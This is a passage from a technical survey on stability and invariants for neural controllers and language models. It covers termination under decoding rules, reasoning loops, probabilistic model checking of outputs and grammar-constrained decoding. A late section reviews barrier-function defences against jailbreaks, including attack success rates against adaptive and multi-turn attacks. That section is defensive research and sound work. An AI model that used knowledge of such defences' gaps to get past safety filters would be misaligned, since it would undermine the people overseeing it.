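Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, apply this to learned controllers. They cap the controller's gain below 1/p and then train the controller for performance, so every controller that training can produce meets the condition. The proof requires an upper bound on the plant's gain, p, and they point out that simulations give only lower bounds. If simulations suggest a gain of 4 but the true value is 6, a controller with c = 0.2 gives pc = 1.2, which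 exceeds 1, so the proof no longer applies.

Their experiment steers simulated wheeled robots around obstacles and one another. They report a plant gain of 18.573 and therefore keep the controller's gain below 1/18.573, or about 0.054. But the printed equations add each movement to the robot's position and have no term that returns it to where it started. One brief push therefore displaces the robot forever, so its output has infinite size and no finite gain exists. Without a finite gain, the small-gain theorem gives no guarantee for the robot as printed. The reported gain can only apply to a robot that another controller has already stabilised.

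The small-gain condition also limits how strongly the controller can react to a sensitive plant. Revay and colleagues avoid this limit for a linear plant with a known model. An ordinary linear controller stabilises the plant, and a contracting network adds a correction, taking as input the difference between the predicted and measured outputs. The correction changes both outputs equally, so it cancels out of the difference and doesn't feed back into the network. The whole system is then contracting for any network gain. This requires an exact model, because otherwise the correction doesn't cancel out.

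### The cost in memory

A contracting network can't hold even one bit forever if its later inputs don't repeat the information. Suppose one run has stored a 0 and another a 1, and both then receive the same inputs. After t steps, the distance between their states is at most K·αᵗ times its initial value, so it eventually falls below any fixed margin needed to tell the two bits apart. With K = 1 and α = 0.99, two states that start 6 apart could take 637 steps to come within 0.01 of each other.

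A recurrent network can be bounded and still retain information. The third cell in the table above has bounded memory and stores a bit for as long as its input stays at 0.8. In a closed loop, even a contracting controller can use the plant to store information. For example, if it has parked a car on the left or the right, it can determine which side from later measurements.

The practical effect of the restriction depends on the task. Miller and Hardt trained ordinary networks, then retrained them with the stability limits and kept all other settings the same.

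| Task | Ordinary recurrent network: unrestricted, stable | LSTM: unrestricted, stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting chorales (lower is better) | 8.9, 8.9 | 8.5, 8.5 |
| Labelling words in travel queries (higher is better) | 94.7, 94.7 | 95.1, 94.6 |
| Predicting words (lower is better) | 146.7, 143.5 | 95.7, 113.2 |
| Predicting characters (lower is better) | 1.8, 1.9 | 1.4, 1.9 |

The stable networks did clearly worse only in the LSTM language results. Miller and Hardt argue that these results overstate how much stability itself hurts performance, because the unrestricted LSTMs also forgot their starting memory on real text, over roughly 80 to 100 steps. If so, the losses may come from the strict conditions on the weights, and a less restrictive design could do better. But a gradient search on sampled text can't show that a network forgets on every input, and none of these tasks tests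 whether a network can keep a fact indefinitely. The results support using contracting networks where old information loses its value anyway, as in many physical systems.

Bonassi and colleagues advise against imposing stability on a model of an unstable plant, because the model may then fit poorly.

### From stability to a safety proof

Contraction limits how far runs can differ from one another, but they may all end up somewhere unsafe, as when a controller steers every run into the same wall. In the example cell, three inputs of 3 take the memory h to 5.25, so the claim that h never exceeds 5 is false. Satisfying the small-gain condition doesn't rule out collisions between the robots of Zakwan and colleagues either. Their training objective penalises collisions, and none occurred in the simulations shown, but this doesn't establish that other runs would be free of them.

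Bonassi and colleagues treat safety verification as a separate task. Stability guarantees that the set of possible outputs is bounded, and they estimate this set by sampling initial states and input sequences of a fixed length. About 3,000 random runs are enough to find a range that, with 99.9999% confidence, a new random run has less than a 1% chance of leaving. This result is statistical and applies to typical inputs, so it does not cover rare inputs or steps beyond the sampled length.

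Contraction can also help prove that a claim holds for every input and at all times. For a balanced pole, Hosseini and colleagues searched from every possible state, which works only if the influence of the starting state fades. It always fades in a contracting network, and if the initial memory is inside the invariant ball, the search needs to cover only starting memories in the ball. A network verifier checks the claim after k unrolled steps from any of these memories, and an ordinary bounded check covers the first k steps.

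The check can still fail on a state that the network never enters, but such a state is at most λᵏ·D away from one that it does enter, where D is the diameter of the ball. If the claim holds with a margin larger than λᵏ·D, a complete verifier with enough time will prove it. For D = 6 and a margin of 0.01, ten copies of the network are enough when λ = 1/2, but 637 are needed when λ = 0.99, and the verifier's work can grow exponentially with the number of copies.

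## The state of a text-generating model and the question of termination

Unlike a contracting network, in which the influence of the past fades at a known rate, a language model keeps its past in the text it generates. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to select the next token. Whether generation terminates depends on the decoding rule as well as the network, since generation from the same network can be certain to finish under one rule and run forever under another.

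### A growing text or a fixed window

If the text can grow without limit, a run never returns to an earlier state, because each step makes the text longer. When all runs start from a single prompt, the closure test for reachable sets can therefore succeed only once every run has ended.

Real models have a context window, a fixed maximum number of tokens, K, that they can read at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain, a system in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The states are all texts of up to K tokens. The text grows until it fills the window, and then each step drops the oldest token to make room for the new one. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and Zekri and colleagues computed the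 whole transition table of a small trained model.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10^4699 full windows, so no program can list them. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that sensible text makes up only a small part of these windows, because few words can follow any given beginning. But even ten plausible continuations after each token would give about 10^1004 windows. If the decoding rule can select any token, a proof must also cover the implausible continuations.

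Because the state space is finite, a run that never ends under a deterministic decoding rule must eventually return to an earlier window, and from there it repeats the same cycle forever. The windows visited up to that point form an inductive invariant that contains no finished text, which proves that the run never ends. The proof requires the whole window to recur. A phrase repeated twenty times in a much larger window is not enough, because the model's next output may depend on how many times the phrase has already occurred in the window.

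The state sometimes includes more than the window. Most systems keep a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, which adds nothing to the state as long as the text in the window determines its contents. With a sliding window, some cached results may depend on tokens that have since dropped out. Two runs with the same window can then continue differently, so the cache belongs in the state. So does any outside memory, such as a file of notes. If that memory can grow without limit, the state space is infinite again, which also lets such a loop imitate any computer program.

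A model that calls tools resembles a controller with a plant. The tool's reply enters the text from outside, like a disturbance, and anything the call changes, such as a database, becomes part of the state.

### What the decoding rule leaves out

Full sampling draws the next token from the model's entire probability distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. For example, a model might have only the tokens a, b and an end token, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at every step.

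| Decoding rule | Tokens it can select | Chance of ending at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full sampling | a, b, end | 10% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | a, b, end | 10% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.8 | a, b | 0 |
| Top-2 | a, b | 0 |
| Greedy | a | 0 |

The model produces the end token after ten steps on average under full sampling, but never produces it under the last three rules. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most likely ones, can miss the end token in the same way.

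### Ending with probability 1

Termination is about the simplest unbounded property of generated text. It is a liveness property, and under sampling it naturally means that the end token arrives with probability 1. If the end token has probability at least 0.01 at every step, sampling from the full distribution runs past 1,000 tokens with probability at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

A model may never stop, even if the end token has a positive probability at every step. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, built from the accumulating cell of the first section with its input fixed at 1. The memory h starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step, and the end token has probability 1/(e^h + 1). This probability is 50% at first, then 27%, then 12%, and falls so quickly that about 30% of runs never end.

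*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that generation ends with probability 1 if the end probability at each step t is at least f(t), where f depends only on the length of the text and the sum f(1) + f(2) + … is infinite. Another example from Du and colleagues has an end probability of 1/(t + 1), which also approaches 0 but has an infinite sum. The chance of continuing past step n is then exactly 1/(n + 1), so generation ends with probability 1, but the average length is infinite.

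A constant bound on the memory is enough to meet the condition. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the memory stays bounded, so do the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and the end probability therefore never falls below some positive constant. An inductive invariant that bounds the memory thus proves termination under full sampling. For example, if the cell above is changed to h' = ReLU(h/2 + 1), the bound h ≤ 2 is inductive. The end probability is then at least 1/(e² + 1), about 12%, at every step, and at most about 3 runs in a million go past 100 tokens.

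Du and colleagues prove that text generated by transformers, the networks behind current language models, also ends with probability 1 under full sampling. This guarantees very little in practice, because the lower bound on the end token's probability can be tiny. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the end token's score is always 30 below all the others, its probability at each step is about 2 × 10^−18. The theorem still applies, but the average text would have about 5 × 10^17 tokens.

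### The theorem on incomplete decoding

Welleck and colleagues call a decoding rule incomplete if it leaves out at least one token at every step. They prove that under such rules, even a model that always ends under full sampling may never end. Their example is a recurrent network with a tanh activation. Its memory starts positive and stays positive because the weights that update it are never negative. The output weights then give the end token a negative score and every other token a positive one. The end token therefore always ranks last, and a rule that drops even just the lowest-ranked token never selects it. This proof is also an invariant argument, since the text never ends because the memory stays positive.

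The theorem shows only that such a model exists, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained ones. They gave each model the first ten tokens of a Wikipedia passage and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of any training sequence. Under greedy decoding, 12.4% of continuations from a tanh network and 1.5% from an LSTM reached that length. Under full sampling, none did. GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, reached a lower limit of 500 tokens in 37.9% of cases under greedy decoding. No experiment can observe an endless text, and some of these continuations might have ended if generation had run longer.

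One remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Dropping other tokens can only raise its probability, so the constant bound for full sampling still applies. In the three-token example, a rule that keeps only the token a and the end token would end the text with probability 1/7 at each step. This remedy doesn't help greedy decoding, which makes no random draw.

### Forcing the end probability upward

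For greedy decoding, Welleck and colleagues changed the model's last layer. Let c be the probability of continuing, which is 1 minus the end probability. In their self-terminating model, each step multiplies c by a factor that the network chooses but that can't exceed 1 − ε:

c' ≤ (1 − ε)·c.

This is the decrease condition for a Lyapunov function. Once c falls below 1/2, the end token is more likely than all other tokens combined, so greedy decoding must select it. With ε = 0.001, that happens within 693 steps. The number of those steps remaining is a quantity of Floyd's kind, called a ranking function. Usually someone has to find one for a given program, but here it is built into the layer, so the proof holds for any weights and any prompt. Beam search with k partial texts needs at most k more steps.

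The guarantee made the models somewhat worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. For the LSTM, ε = 0.001 removed all long texts and raised perplexity from 178 to 186. For GPT-2, the share of long texts fell from 37.9% to 0, but perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, attribute this cost to the rule that the end probability can never fall. Suppose the training data contain "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." After "boy", the end probability should be 1/2. If the text goes on, it should drop to 0 until the second sentence is complete, but the self-terminating model can't lower it again. Choi and colleagues therefore let the end probability move freely above a floor that rises with the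 step number t:

end probability at step t ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^t.

The ranking argument still works, because the floor eventually passes 1/2. The table gives the reported results for a version of GPT-2 with greedy decoding. The last column follows from the formula.

| Model | Perplexity | Texts longer than 1,000 tokens | Limit guaranteed for greedy decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 20.72 | 27% | none |
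| Floor with ε = 0.00001 | 20.69 | 23% | about 69,000 tokens |
| Floor with ε = 0.0001 | 20.86 | 22% | about 6,900 tokens |
| Floor with ε = 0.0005 | 21.63 | 7% | about 1,400 tokens |

The smallest ε does not worsen perplexity, but its guarantee is of no use here because GPT-2's window holds only 1,024 tokens. The difference between 27% and 23% is well within the variation between training runs. On smaller recurrent networks, Choi and colleagues could follow texts up to 100,000 tokens. The new layer brought the share of unfinished texts to 0 on these networks, while the share levelled off above 0 for the ordinary models.

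A floor that depends only on length also makes long answers less likely. Under full sampling, the chance that a text continues for n steps is at most (1 − ε)^(n(n + 1)/2). For at least half of all texts to reach 10,000 tokens, ε can be no larger than about 1.4 × 10^−8, and the limit for greedy decoding is then about 50 million tokens. A model that writes both short replies and long chains of reasoning would need a floor that also depends on the task.

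### Repetition and endless reasoning since 2025

Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to get stuck in a loop. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, chosen to provoke loops. The table compares LoopBench with AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems.

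| Model | Runs that loop on AIME 2025 | Runs that loop on LoopBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 62.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 0% | 4.7% |

Ordinary benchmarks can therefore almost completely miss a model's tendency to loop. When a loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped sharply, and its internal activations became nearly identical from one repetition to the next. A model in this state is close to a deterministic system on a cycle, which helps explain why sampling often fails to break the loop.

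Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often a random 40-token prompt produces a response longer than 20,000 tokens. Because such responses can be too rare to count directly, the method keeps the 10% of prompts with the longest responses, generates variants whose responses are at least as long, and repeats. After three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about a third of the responses exceeded 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.03%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's long responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget, so the user would have received no answer.

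Open models varied far more, from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning on the same kind of prompt. Users rarely type random tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say the figures do not estimate how often this happens in use.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute many loops to errors in learning. They trained a small transformer to walk through a graph from a start node to a goal. The training walks move toward the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction, the model can't tell which of five paths leads toward the goal, so it divides the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most likely single move, so greedy decoding keeps choosing it.

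Tests on real models fit this account. With greedy decoding on AIME problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it learned from, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Making the sampling more random removed most of the loops but not the underlying error. In a version of the graph task whose training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model's walks still averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

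Changing the decoding rule to discourage repetition can also keep a model from stopping. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when they have to write long lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model looped in 7 of 8 runs. In one of them it gave mostly correct names up to number 47, then wrote "Volans" for all the rest. A repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred, reduced such loops. But a strong penalty also suppressed words that code needs to repeat, and on one coding prompt 22 of 30 responses from another Gemma model ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax.

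Lazaridis and colleagues then edited a few of the models' internal components, which reduced the number of loops from 46 to 12 in 384 runs with new prompts and random seeds. When the two larger models had more tokens available, the remaining failures changed form. The models generated thousands of tokens of text that rephrased and expressed doubt about a fact they could not recall, but the text did not repeat word for word, so a program that looks for repeated text would miss these failures.

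### Budgets and outer loops

Developers usually prevent endless text by limiting the number of tokens. The limit minus the number of tokens generated is a ranking function for any model, so every run stops, but the limit does not guarantee an answer. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), 942 of 1,600 attempts at medical reasoning tasks reached the limit, and only 14 of those produced any visible text. The paper argues that more tokens would not have helped, because the expected answers are short. That is plausible, but when hidden reasoning is cut off at the limit, an observer cannot tell whether it was about to finish.

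The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a token limit that applies only to reasoning. On some prompts, small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models never ended their reasoning, and their benchmark scores were near zero, so the evaluators forced them to start answering after 32,000 tokens. The evaluators suspect that these models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

Sometimes a model fails to stop for a simpler reason. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model that often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Its training data had end tokens in the right places, but the training loss excluded them, so this stage of training never taught the model to predict one.

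A program that calls a model repeatedly may not terminate, even if every response does. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) studies a program that prompts a model for facts about a subject, then prompts it about every new name in the reply, until no new names appear. Of five models run locally, two reached that point and three were still producing new names after 96 hours. One of them kept adding a syllable to the same name, and the program counted each version as new.

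*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several stopping conditions for programs in which a model uses tools, including a cap on steps, typically 20 to 50, and a check for lack of progress, such as three identical outputs in a row. Only a cap or a budget guarantees that the program stops. The progress check would not have detected the growing name, because no two outputs were the same.

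## Checking properties of generated text

Users may need to check properties of a generated text other than whether it ends. A factory may need every generated plan to list its operations in a workable order, and a publisher may want to know how often a model reproduces a protected passage. A program can bound the probability that a text has such a property, for a given prompt and a short output, by exploring the texts that the model can generate.

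*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) builds a Markov chain whose states are prefixes (the texts generated so far). Each transition appends one token, with the probability the model assigns to that token. Every transition makes the prefix longer, so the chain has no cycles, and a program can calculate the exact probability of each kind of ending by working backwards from the finished texts. The method uses a depth limit of 20 tokens instead of an invariant.

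### Pruning the chain and bounding what is lost

Even with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^34 texts of 20 tokens, so the program has to leave most of them out. When a token's probability is below 0.5%, or a text's total probability falls below 0.01%, the program moves that probability to a "low probability" state, where the run stops. Texts that reach the depth limit go to a "truncated" state, and texts that break the required output format go to an "invalid" state.

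Suppose that at every step a model produces the end token with probability 0.5, the token "a" with probability 0.48 and the token "b" with probability 0.02. We drop tokens with probability below 0.05 and stop after three tokens, counting the end token. The three finished texts contain zero, one and two a's, and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.24 and 0.115, which add up to 0.855. Of the remaining probability, 0.034 is assigned to "low probability" and 0.111 to "truncated".

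How likely is the text to end without containing b? The three finished texts show that the probability is at least 0.855. In the best case, all the lost probability also belongs to such texts, so the upper bound is 1. (The true value is 0.5/0.52, or about 0.962.) Spieker and colleagues prove that this reasoning holds for every property of finished texts:

kept ≤ true probability ≤ kept + low probability + truncated.

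"Invalid" does not appear in the upper bound because no continuation can repair a text that has broken the format.

A violation is a text that ends and contains b. No such text remains in the chain, so the calculated probability is 0. The true probability is about 0.038, and the theorem only bounds it between 0 and 0.145. A calculated probability above 0 proves that the model can produce a violation, but the model may still be able to produce one when the result is 0, because the program may have pruned every text that contains it. Rare errors are also the ones that pruning is most likely to remove.

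Refinement narrows the gap by repeatedly exploring the most probable dropped branches. In the example, the most probable one has "b" as its first token. The program explores it and finds the text "b" followed by the end token, with probability 0.01, which proves that the violation can occur.

### Manufacturing plans and molecules

The main test used a small GPT-2 model with four layers and 53 tokens, which reads a mechanical part's description and writes a sequence of manufacturing operations. A valid sequence starts with one operation that gives the part its shape, continues with any operations that remove material, and ends with any that finish the surface. Spieker and colleagues studied eight versions of the model, trained on between 1% and 70% of the 7,840 possible parts, and built a chain for each test part, 37,554 chains in all. The table shows five versions. Its last column gives the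 share of test parts for which the chain proves at least a 0.9 probability that a sampled sequence is complete and correctly ordered.

| Share of parts used in training | Test accuracy | Probability kept in finished plans | Low probability | Parts with proved ordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.155 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.093 | 57.6% |
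| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.051 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 0.026 | 100% |

Test accuracy can't distinguish the last three versions because it considers only the plan that greedy decoding selects, while the chain also covers what sampling might produce. From 10% training onwards, no plan left in any chain was in the wrong order. The proofs missing from the third row, where the figure is 57.6%, are therefore due to dropped probability and don't show that the model gets the order wrong. Dropped probability also means that the 70% version could still produce a wrongly ordered plan in up to about 2.6% of samples.

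Five rounds of refinement on 50 parts lowered the median dropped probability from 0.027 to 0.021 for the 70% version, and only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version. Lowering the threshold for dropping tokens to 0.01% still left about 1.9% of the probability unexplored in a sample of parts for the 70% version. Spieker and colleagues attribute this remainder to valid alternative plans that are individually rare. That may be right, but confirming it with the chain would require exploring those plans.

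The chain also gives the most likely violation, which is the shortest path to a violation when each transition has length −log p, where p is its probability. For the 1% version, this was a plan that started with grinding, a finishing operation, before the part had been shaped. Its probability was 0.35%, and greedy decoding would never have produced it.

If the probability p that one sample satisfies a condition is known, we can also predict how well repeated sampling would work, since at least one of N samples satisfies the condition with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If sampling were less random than usual, ten attempts by the 1% version would include a correctly ordered plan for practically every part, and a program could find it by checking the order.

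The second test used a model that generates molecules as strings of symbols, with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Spieker and colleagues gave it the short beginnings of 200 strings and used the chemistry program RDKit to check whether each finished string described a possible molecule. The chains were much larger than in the first test, averaging 13,150 states, and each took about eight minutes to build.

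For 90 of the 200 beginnings, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. Among these, finished strings held 0.248 of the probability on average and valid molecules only 0.084, so about two-thirds of the finished probability belonged to invalid molecules. These figures leave out the remaining three-quarters or so of the probability. Truncated texts held only 0.018 of the probability on average across the 200 beginnings, so the depth limit can't explain most of what is missing, although the paper gives it as the main source of uncertainty. For the reason given above, the chains also can't establish the paper's claim that the model never produces a valid molecule for the other 110 beginnings.

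### Larger language models, a few tokens at a time

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) had earlier applied the same idea to general language models such as Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral. At each step, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total or it reaches a maximum number of tokens. The outputs were two to ten tokens long.

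One test extended the phrase "The player won because" by five tokens and counted words that refer to men or women. Mistral-7B produced a text that leaned male with probability 3.65% and one that leaned female with probability 0.30%. Each chain had over 250,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. Another test gave two Gemma models the opening words of the novel *Lolita*. The larger model's continuation closely matched the original with probability 33%, and the smaller model's with probability 6%.

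A score of zero is even weaker evidence here, because the gender test kept only 80% of the probability at each step. Up to 67% could be lost over five steps, and more wherever the test reached its limit of 15 tokens before reaching 80%. Gemma-7B scored 0 for both genders, but Gross and colleagues note that it did not produce useful output for this phrase.

### Decisions without memory

A language model can control a system without carrying a growing text from one step to the next. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), a program describes the current state of a simulated environment in a fresh prompt, reads the model's chosen action from the reply, and then discards the prompt and reply. The state of the loop is therefore the state of the environment. If the environment has finitely many states, the program can explore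 every state the model's choices can lead to, so its results hold for runs of any length.

One environment is a frozen lake with 16 cells, four of them holes. The player has to cross between opposite corners, but each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The probability that the player eventually fell into a hole was 0 with Mistral-7B, 96% to 98% with the other four models tested, and 18% with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

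Mistral's player can reach only four cells, however, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven, so it never gets there. The numbers of states and transitions are consistent with the model always answering "up" along the top row, where the player can then move only by slipping sideways. The four cells include the start, no step leaves them and none of them is a hole, so they form an inductive invariant for a loop that contains a trained language model, though not a very useful one.

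The other environments gave similar proofs. In one, a taxi must not run out of fuel. It never ran out with two of the five models but was certain to with the other three. In a simplified stock market, three models could never go bankrupt, while Llama 3.2 went bankrupt with probability 15%. The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before answering, ran past the five-hour limit.

These results depend on fixed random seeds, which make the model always give the same answer to the same prompt. If the model sampled a new answer each time, a safe set would have to remain closed under every action with positive probability. A single rare "down" from the top row of the lake could lead to a hole. The proofs also don't apply to a model with a memory of its earlier moves, because the same cell could then lead to different answers.

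### Enforcing a grammar at every step

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents a model from writing certain things, instead of checking what it might write. It forces the output to belong to a formal language, such as the set of all valid JSON documents. At each step, a program finds the tokens that still allow a valid ending, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to 0 and rescales the remaining probabilities. *ChopChop* (2025) describes the principle as the invariant that the text so far can always be continued into a valid string.

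This invariant meets the three obligations from the first section, regardless of the network's weights. The empty text satisfies it if the language contains at least one string. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) permits a token v after a text x only if some string y makes xvy valid, which gives consecution. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) permits the end token only if x is already a valid string, so the model can't finish with an invalid one.

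Consider strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, with a vocabulary that also includes a token made of two closing brackets. The program needs to store only the number of brackets currently open.

| Text so far | Open brackets | May add "(" | May add ")" | May add "))" | May end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| ( | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
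| (( | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (()) | 0 | yes | no | no | yes |

If one bracket is open and the model gives these four choices probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, only the first two remain, and rescaling raises them to 25% and 75%. The invariant is that the number of open brackets never falls below 0. This count summarises the growing text in one number, so the invariant works for any length. With several kinds of bracket, one number is not enough, so the program keeps a stack that records which kind to close next.

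For a general grammar, the program has to decide whether a text can still be completed. *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) converts any context-free grammar (the usual kind for programming languages) into a slightly larger one that generates exactly the beginnings of the original strings. An ordinary parser can then check whether the text is one of those beginnings.

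The invariant does not guarantee that the text ends. A model that gives opening brackets high probability could keep opening them forever, and a token limit would then cut the text off with brackets still open. A stronger invariant avoids this by requiring r ≥ d + 1, where d is the number of open brackets and r is the number of tokens left. This leaves enough tokens to close every bracket and end the text. Closing a bracket preserves the condition, but opening one is permitted only if r ≥ d + 3. The model then always finishes a balanced string within the limit.

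### Form and meaning

A grammar can guarantee balanced brackets in "(2 + 2 = 5)" but not correct arithmetic. Similarly, a string in the molecule test can be complete and still describe an impossible molecule. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) gives a simpler example, marking names in a text. The output should repeat the input exactly, apart from the marks, but no context-free grammar fixed in advance can require an exact copy of an arbitrary input. Once the input is known, a program can build a constraint for that text. Constraints on meaning are harder because somebody has to define them precisely, and then a program has to decide whether a partial text can still satisfy them.

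Enforcing the form can even make the content worse. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that the program checks only whether a valid completion exists, not how likely the model is to write it. Suppose "ax" and "by" are the only valid strings, and the model starts with "a" 90% of the time and with "b" 10% of the time. After "a", it writes "x" with probability 1%, and after "b", it writes "y" with probability 90%. If we sampled without the constraint and kept only the valid strings, 91% of them would be "by". With the constraint, 90% of the outputs are "ax", because the model still starts with "a" 90% of the time and must then continue with "x". *GrammarRL* trains the model with the constraint active, so that it can learn to choose beginnings that lead to good valid outputs.

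### Barrier functions for text

No grammar defines harmful text, so several groups have trained a network to recognise it and used that network as a barrier function. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) filters the tokens that Llama 3 generates in this way, using a second language model, RoBERTa, to evaluate the text. Such a filter can ensure that the evaluator classifies the text as acceptable, but not that the text is harmless. It may also run out of acceptable tokens, because acceptable text may have no acceptable continuation.

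In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) place the barrier on the activations of one layer inside the language model. They label whole responses as safe or unsafe and train small networks to separate the corresponding activations. Every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including any harmless opening words. During generation, a formula adjusts the activations whenever they fall outside the learned safe region.

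The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. "Standard" is the average over nine known attack methods, and "adaptive" is an attack that optimises against the defended model. The last column gives scores on a mathematics test.

| Model | Standard attacks: before, after | Adaptive attack: before, after | Mathematics: before, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5, 0.0 | 70, 53 | 74.2, 73.7 |
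| Ministral-8B | 51.2, 0.8 | 74, 19.6 | 64.2, 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1, 1.3 | 72, 1.6 | 20.9, 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9, 0.7 | 62, 24.8 | 24.9, 13.0 |

This is a strong defence against familiar attacks, though it halved Qwen's mathematics score. It does not establish an invariant, because no proof covers how the language model computes the next activations from the next token. Tran and colleagues prove only that their adjustment satisfies the barrier condition if the activations move for one step as the formula assumes. Even under that assumption, the setting in the table removes only about 1% of a violation per token, so halving the violation takes about 69 tokens. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee concerns activations and does not cover the worst case for text.

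*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) applies a barrier to whole conversations, in which a user may approach a harmful request gradually. One network summarises the conversation as a state and predicts how each new message changes it, and another predicts whether the reply will be unsafe. The theorem, much like an ordinary invariant proof, shows that the modelled conversation stays safe if the current state is safe for every possible next message and every such message leads to a state with the same property.

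However, the two conditions are training targets. Hu and colleagues penalise violations on recorded attacks and assume that each recorded message is the worst one possible at that point. A network verifier could in principle check the conditions for a whole region of messages, but the result would apply to the learned model of conversations, not the language model. *TRACE* (2026) tested the released barrier with a Llama model and reports that the barrier's training conversations came from four attack methods used against GPT-3.5-turbo.

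Some barrier conditions do have proofs, but these apply to an idealised transformer. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, treat the passage through the layers as continuous motion and assume that a controller can steer the first token's representation. They prove that, under mild conditions, steering it is enough to keep the last token's representation below a toxicity threshold. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a safety margin and simulate a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. None of the 150 runs crossed the threshold, but 1.3% entered the margin, perhaps because the simulation moves in discrete steps while the theorem assumes continuous control.

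Time in these proofs means depth in the network. Each new token starts another pass with a new initial state, and the theorem covers that pass only if the initial state meets the theorem's conditions. The proofs do not show that one pass produces a suitable initial state for the next, so they do not provide an invariant for the generation loop.

### The search for a proved invariant

A brief literature search found no proved inductive invariant for the text of a trained language model running without an external constraint. This excludes facts that hold for every transformer, such as the positive lower bound on the end token's probability. The closest results are the closed sets of environment states in the frozen lake and the other simulations, where the model's text does not carry over between steps.

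The search mostly found work in the opposite direction, in which language models propose invariants for ordinary programs. Examples include *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) and *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025). In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a model reads a program and suggests candidate invariants until the solver Z3 confirms that one meets the three obligations.

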